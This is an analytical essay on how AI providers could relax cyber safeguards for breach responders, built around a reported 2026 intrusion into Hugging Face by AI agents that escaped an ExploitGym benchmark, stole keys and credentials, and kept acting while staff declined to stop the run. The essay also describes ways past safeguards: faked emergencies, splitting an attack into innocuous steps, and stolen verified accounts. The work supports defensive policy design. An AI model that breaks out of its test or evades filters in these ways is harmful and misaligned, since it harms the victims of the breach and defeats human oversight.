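Looser safeguards help a responder only if they take effect while the answer is still useful. There are six main ways to arrange this. A provider can approve defenders before any incident, or grant access immediately during one and review it afterwards. A victim can hire a response firm and rely on that firm's approval, or ask a national response team or similar body to vouch for it. A provider can also judge requests by their content alone, regardless of who is asking. The victim can also keep a local model, which it can use without anyone's permission.

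Hugging Face's breach is a good test of these designs because so much of its timeline is public. The main gap is the hour of detection, which the company has not published.

### What a two-day review would have cost

If Hugging Face's staff recognised the attack at 08:00 UTC on Monday 13 July, the agents' last recorded action came 6 hours and 14 minutes later, after staff had cut the agents' network access.

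Anthropic now aims to decide on basic verified access within two days. A company that applied at 08:00 on Monday could wait until 08:00 on Wednesday for an answer, almost 42 hours after the agents had gone. A review of that length would take up about two of the three days between detection and Hugging Face's public disclosure. The log analysis took only hours once the team had a model that would do it.

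A two-day review would have been too slow even if the attack had been detected earlier. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, notes that the weekend's alerts never paged the on-call team. If one had paged somebody at 19:53 on Saturday, when the agents had full control of one machine, a two-day review starting then would have ended on Monday evening, more than five hours after the agents' last action. By noze's daily counts, the agents carried out 5,022 actions on Sunday and Monday. Two days is four fifths of the roughly 60 hours they spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

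A real team would start containment without waiting for a language model, and it might have ended the breach on Saturday night if it had been paged earlier. Hugging Face needed a model for the slower job of listing the stolen credentials.

The times in this table run from detection. They are estimates, except for Hugging Face's own experience with a local model.

| Design | Status in December 2026 | First useful answer | Who is left out |
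|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment beforehand | In use | Minutes | Anyone who has not enrolled |
| Emergency access | Proposal | Minutes | Companies without an established account |
| Hired response firm | In use | Hours, if the firm already has approval | Victims who cannot pay, or whose firm lacks approval |
| Vouching | Proposal | Hours, if someone is on duty | Victims that no trusted body knows |
| Content rules | Partly in use | Seconds | Responders who need a high-risk answer |
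| Local fallback | In use | Minutes if ready; up to three days for Hugging Face | Teams without the hardware or skills |

### Enrolment before an incident

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer defender access programs. If Hugging Face had already joined Anthropic's program, it could have resubmitted its log to Opus within minutes, though some blocks might have remained.

Enrolment leaves good records because the provider knows which organisation sent each request and usually keeps the text. Enrolment also has support from people who want to keep strong safeguards for everyone else. After the breach, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, argued for replacing a uniform refusal layer with "controlled capability allocation", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

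Verified accounts become targets for theft, because a thief can skip the identity check and work under the looser safeguards until somebody notices. One file of secrets that the July agents stole held 136 keys, according to Hatagale. If a key to a verified AI account had been among them, the agents could have sent requests to a hosted model in their victim's name.

To prevent account theft, providers usually require physical security keys and credentials that expire quickly. These make theft harder, but the agents also stole a signing key, which let them issue their own valid short-lived tokens. A responder can reduce the risk further by keeping the verified account off the company's ordinary network, with a separate login on a clean laptop. This is sensible during a breach anyway, since the intruder may be reading the company's email. It also lets the provider treat a request from any other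 machine as suspicious.

### Relying on somebody else's approval

Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists during its investigation. If one of their firms had already been approved to use a hosted model for clients, it could have started that Monday, once it and Hugging Face had signed a contract and moved the logs.

Some companies may have such a firm's tools installed before a breach. TJS Security Command Center's *OpenAI GPT-5.4-Cyber and TAC Program Establish First Formal Governance Framework* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike joined OpenAI's scheme in April and built a specialised OpenAI model into its security products.

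A response firm is hard to fool with an invented breach because its analysts see the victim's systems, talk to the victim's managers and send an invoice. But a stolen login is more dangerous at the firm than at the victim. The firm submits malware for many clients every day, so a thief's requests would stand out less there than at a company that rarely submits any. The firm's case file and the provider's logs would help anyone investigating misuse afterwards.

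Vetting tends to favour large organisations, which have security staff, clear legal records and money for an incident-response firm. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue made a similar complaint in July, writing that all defenders needed more powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". The best solution is to let a trusted body vet many small organisations at once.

National response teams are obvious candidates to vouch for applicants seeking AI access, as is FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association of such teams. This is only a proposal, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published terms let an outside body approve an applicant. The closest existing arrangement is OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC, which supports American public bodies during incidents. American export rules also give certain national response teams special treatment,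 so governments have some experience of relying on these teams.

A victim would report its breach to the national team. A duty officer would call the company on a number the team already had, then send the provider a signed notice with the company's account ID, an incident number and an expiry date. This would confirm that the company has an incident and wants help with it, which an ordinary identity check cannot do. It would also leave a record that neither the victim nor the provider controls.

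Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, so it would probably have been willing to ask. A wait of a few hours seems plausible on a Monday morning. Late on a Saturday, the wait would depend on who was on duty, and a campaign against 200 organisations could produce more requests than the team could handle.

Vouching also requires a provider to decide which governments to trust. A state that employs hackers could vouch for them as incident responders. Refusing to accept that state's word would protect the provider, but it would also shut out genuine victims there. FIRST depends less on any one government, but its members are mostly response teams, so a small manufacturer would still need one of them to agree to help.

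### Emergency access with later review

Under emergency access, a customer who declares an incident immediately gets looser safeguards and goes through a review afterwards. No major provider publishes a process for this, although OpenAI reportedly made an exception for OpenCode.

Some hospitals have a similar arrangement for medical records, called "break-glass" access. A doctor who lacks permission to open a patient's file can override the restriction in an emergency, and someone later checks whether the reason was genuine. The hospital knows who the doctor is and can discipline them, whereas an AI provider may know only a company name and a payment card.

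Declaring an incident would have been about as fast for Hugging Face as prior enrolment, because the company already had access to hosted models through commercial accounts. It could have declared one at 08:00 and resubmitted the same log a few minutes later.

An attacker could make the same declaration. AsiaOne reported that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches had tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence. Hatagale points out that an attacker can take as long as they like to prepare a way past a model's rules, while a victim under attack has no time to prepare. An intruder could even attach real logs from the network they had broken into. If reviewers closed the account the next day, the attacker would still have the model's answers.

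The best safeguard against false emergencies is to limit emergency access to answers that are of little use to an attacker. It could cover decoding messages, explaining malware and writing detection rules, but exclude writing new exploits. An attacker who faked an emergency would then gain little that open-weight models do not already offer, while a real responder could use a stronger model during an incident.

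A provider could add further limits:

- The access expires after, say, 72 hours.
- Only accounts with some months of normal use qualify.
- The provider immediately notifies the account's other administrators and a security contact registered in advance.

The notice is especially useful when an account is stolen, because a thief who declared an emergency would alert the owner. The account-age requirement is less satisfactory, because it excludes a small company that has never bought access to a hosted model, and a criminal can meet it by opening an account and waiting.

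Checking identities in advance would solve part of this. A company could enrol in January but keep the ordinary safeguards until it declared an incident in July. Outside an incident, its account would be less useful to a thief than one with permanent access. Professional responders, who handle malware every day, would still need permanent access, but most companies would not.

Later review also needs reviewers who will act on what they find. OpenAI reports that its monitoring software detected agents scanning its research network on 27 June. On-call staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents being tested on the same benchmark broke into Hugging Face. Those staff were judging their own company's models and could see the systems involved. The decision would be harder for a reviewer who had only a stranger's prompts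 and a claim of emergency.

### Rules that judge the content of a request

A provider can avoid identity checks by considering only what the user asks the model to do. Linder and colleagues published the most detailed version of this idea in February 2026. Providers already sort requests into categories, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but this framework remains a proposal. Security experts applied it to sample requests by hand, and the paper includes no software to automate this.

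The framework has five properties:

| Property | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Almost none, minimal, meaningful, near-full |
| Offensive risk | The likelihood and severity of harm if the user is malicious | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer supplies | Novice, or about 1–3, 3–10 or over 10 years' experience |
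| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such requests | Five levels, from extremely rare to extremely common |

The first three estimate how useful an answer would be to an attacker. Contribution and complexity indicate how much the answer raises the chance of a successful attack. An answer that completes a step requiring ten years' experience raises that chance more than one that completes a step a beginner could manage. Risk measures how bad the attack would be. An answer may support several attacks, so the paper suggests either averaging the estimates or using the worst one.

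Benefit and frequency estimate the value to defenders. A small improvement that thousands of people request can be worth more than a large one that hardly anyone needs. Complexity also counts toward this value, since an expert answer is especially useful to a defender who is not an expert. A highly technical answer can therefore score high on usefulness to both defenders and attackers.

The paper offers three sample policies as decision trees. It gives no formula for weighing the two sides, because that depends on how much risk a provider will accept. The strictest policy uses only two of the five properties, and allows a request if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Linder and colleagues expect it to block many legitimate requests. The other two policies use all five.

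The properties may work better than a list of forbidden techniques. Take two requests for help making software start automatically, one on a Cisco network device and the other on Windows. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same category, because intruders use automatic starting to keep their access to a system. But Windows administrators do this all the time, and antivirus software has a good chance of catching abuse. The experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users. A provider could reasonably allow the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

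#### Why the framework ignores stated intent

Linder and colleagues told their experts to disregard any purpose the user gave, because a provider usually cannot check it. Their test with two opening passages shows how easily a stated purpose can sway a model.

The framework keeps one indirect clue about intent by treating uncommon requests as slightly more suspicious, with the caveat that many legitimate tasks are rare. This could count against responders, because a serious breach is rare for most companies and leads to requests they would never otherwise make. A provider could correct for this by measuring how common a request is among response teams instead of all users.

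#### Two requests compared

Suppose a responder has captured the exploit that an intruder used against a web server. The responder first asks the model to explain the code, then asks for a new working exploit to check that the patch holds. The paper does not rate these exact requests, but its scales suggest something like this:

| | Explain the captured exploit | Write a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
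| Offensive action contribution | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | 3–10 years' experience | 3–10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Moderate |
| Frequency | Quite common | Quite uncommon |
| Strictest policy | Allow | Refuse |
| Middle policy | Allow | Refuse |
| Most permissive policy | Allow | Allow |

Explaining a working exploit adds fairly little to an attack, because anyone who submits one already has it. The explanation tells the responder which versions are vulnerable and what traces to search for on other machines. Writing an exploit is the main technical work of the attack. The experts gave the same "meaningful" rating to a request to find flaws in some code and write exploits for them. The software developer Simon Willison similarly argues that a model able to act on flaws is much more dangerous than one that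 can only discover them.

The risk rating also depends on the target. If the exploit worked against a hospital's power system, the rating would rise, and a model following the strictest policy might refuse even to explain the exploit.

Rules like the middle policy would have helped Hugging Face with most of its work. Decoding the agents' messages, listing stolen credentials and putting events in order all have a clear defensive benefit. The team could have had answers as soon as it submitted the log, without an application or fee, and so could a small company or an independent researcher. An impostor or thief would gain nothing beyond what every user gets. The records would be limited, though, because an ordinary usage log does not show whether there was a breach or who had authority over the servers.

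The rules still need software that can apply them. Even the experts sometimes disagreed, for example over how much experience it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. A classifier would have to make similar judgements about thousands of log entries, and its mistakes would again wrongly block legitimate requests. Hatagale recommends replaying Hugging Face's recovered log to see when a company's alarms would go off. A provider could also run the same log through its safeguards to see what they block.

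An attacker can also split an operation into steps that each look harmless. Hatagale argues that checking one action at a time works against an intruder who has to be careful, but not against one who can tolerate thousands of failures. Linder and colleagues accept that a provider would also have to look for patterns across requests. They suggest that a later version could distinguish giving advice from carrying out an action. This would suit responders, who often need a model to explain an intruder's command but seldom need it to run the command.

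### A local fallback model

Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 is the only one of these designs with a detailed public record from this breach. If the company had already had a tested model running, it could have gotten its first answer within minutes.

An impostor gains nothing from a defender's local model, since anyone can download the same one. The only records of its use are the team's own, which protects confidential evidence but means no outside party can check how the team used the model. A local model also remains available if a provider rejects an application, suspends an account or has an outage. noze recommends that teams that can afford a local model name it as the fallback in their incident response plan.

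### An illustrative calculation

The case for exempting verified users depends on how many false blocks the exemption prevents and how much extra misuse it allows. Providers haven't published the figures needed to calculate this, so the numbers here are invented to show the method.

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 dual-use requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter stops 95% of the malicious requests and 20% of the 9,900 legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 1,980 legitimate requests and lets 5 malicious ones through.

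Now suppose the provider exempts verified users, who send 60% of the legitimate requests. The filter then checks the other 3,960 legitimate requests and blocks 792. Two malicious requests also come from verified accounts, sent by an impostor or an account thief, and both succeed. The filter misses 5% of the other 98, or 4.9, so about 7 malicious requests succeed in total.

| | Filter applies to everyone | Verified users exempt |
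|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests blocked | 1,980 | 792 |
| Malicious requests let through | 5 | About 7 |

The exemption prevents 1,188 false blocks and lets through 1.9 more malicious requests, so it is worthwhile if answering one malicious request does less harm than about 625 false blocks. If each false block wastes $50 of somebody's time, the break-even point is about $31,000 of harm per malicious request answered.

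Explaining a captured script probably does far less harm than that, especially if an open-weight model would have explained it anyway, while a working exploit for a widely used program could do far more. So the same exemption can be a good idea for one task and a bad one for another, even if the error rates are identical.

The result also depends on enrolment. If verified users sent 10% of the legitimate requests, the exemption would prevent only 198 false blocks but still let in the same two malicious requests. The break-even point would then fall to about $5,200.

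A high overall enrolment rate can hide a failure during breaches. Suppose 500 of the legitimate requests come from teams in the middle of an incident, and only 50 of those come from enrolled teams. Without the exemption, the filter would block 100 of the 500. The exemption prevents only 10 of those blocks, even though it cuts total false blocks by 60%. Most of the benefit goes to security companies doing routine work.

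Emergency access could cover the other 450 requests and prevent the remaining 90 blocks. If attackers fake emergencies for 10 of their requests, all 10 succeed, whereas the filter would have let through an average of 0.5, so emergency access adds 9.5 malicious answers. If each block costs $50, emergency access breaks even at only about $470 of harm per malicious answer. But a block during a live breach may cost much more than one on an ordinary day. At $5,000 per block, the break-even point rises to about $47,000, higher than for ordinary enrolment despite the many false emergencies. Limiting emergency access to low-risk answers makes it easier to keep the harm per malicious answer below either figure.

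Counting individual requests probably makes exemptions look safer than they are, because an attack usually takes many answers. Five malicious requests that slip past a filter might come from five different people, none of whom gets enough help to finish an attack. An impostor with a verified account could get all the answers one after another. The provider can see those requests together and has checked the name on the account, but it has to recognise the attack and close the account before it gives the last answer.
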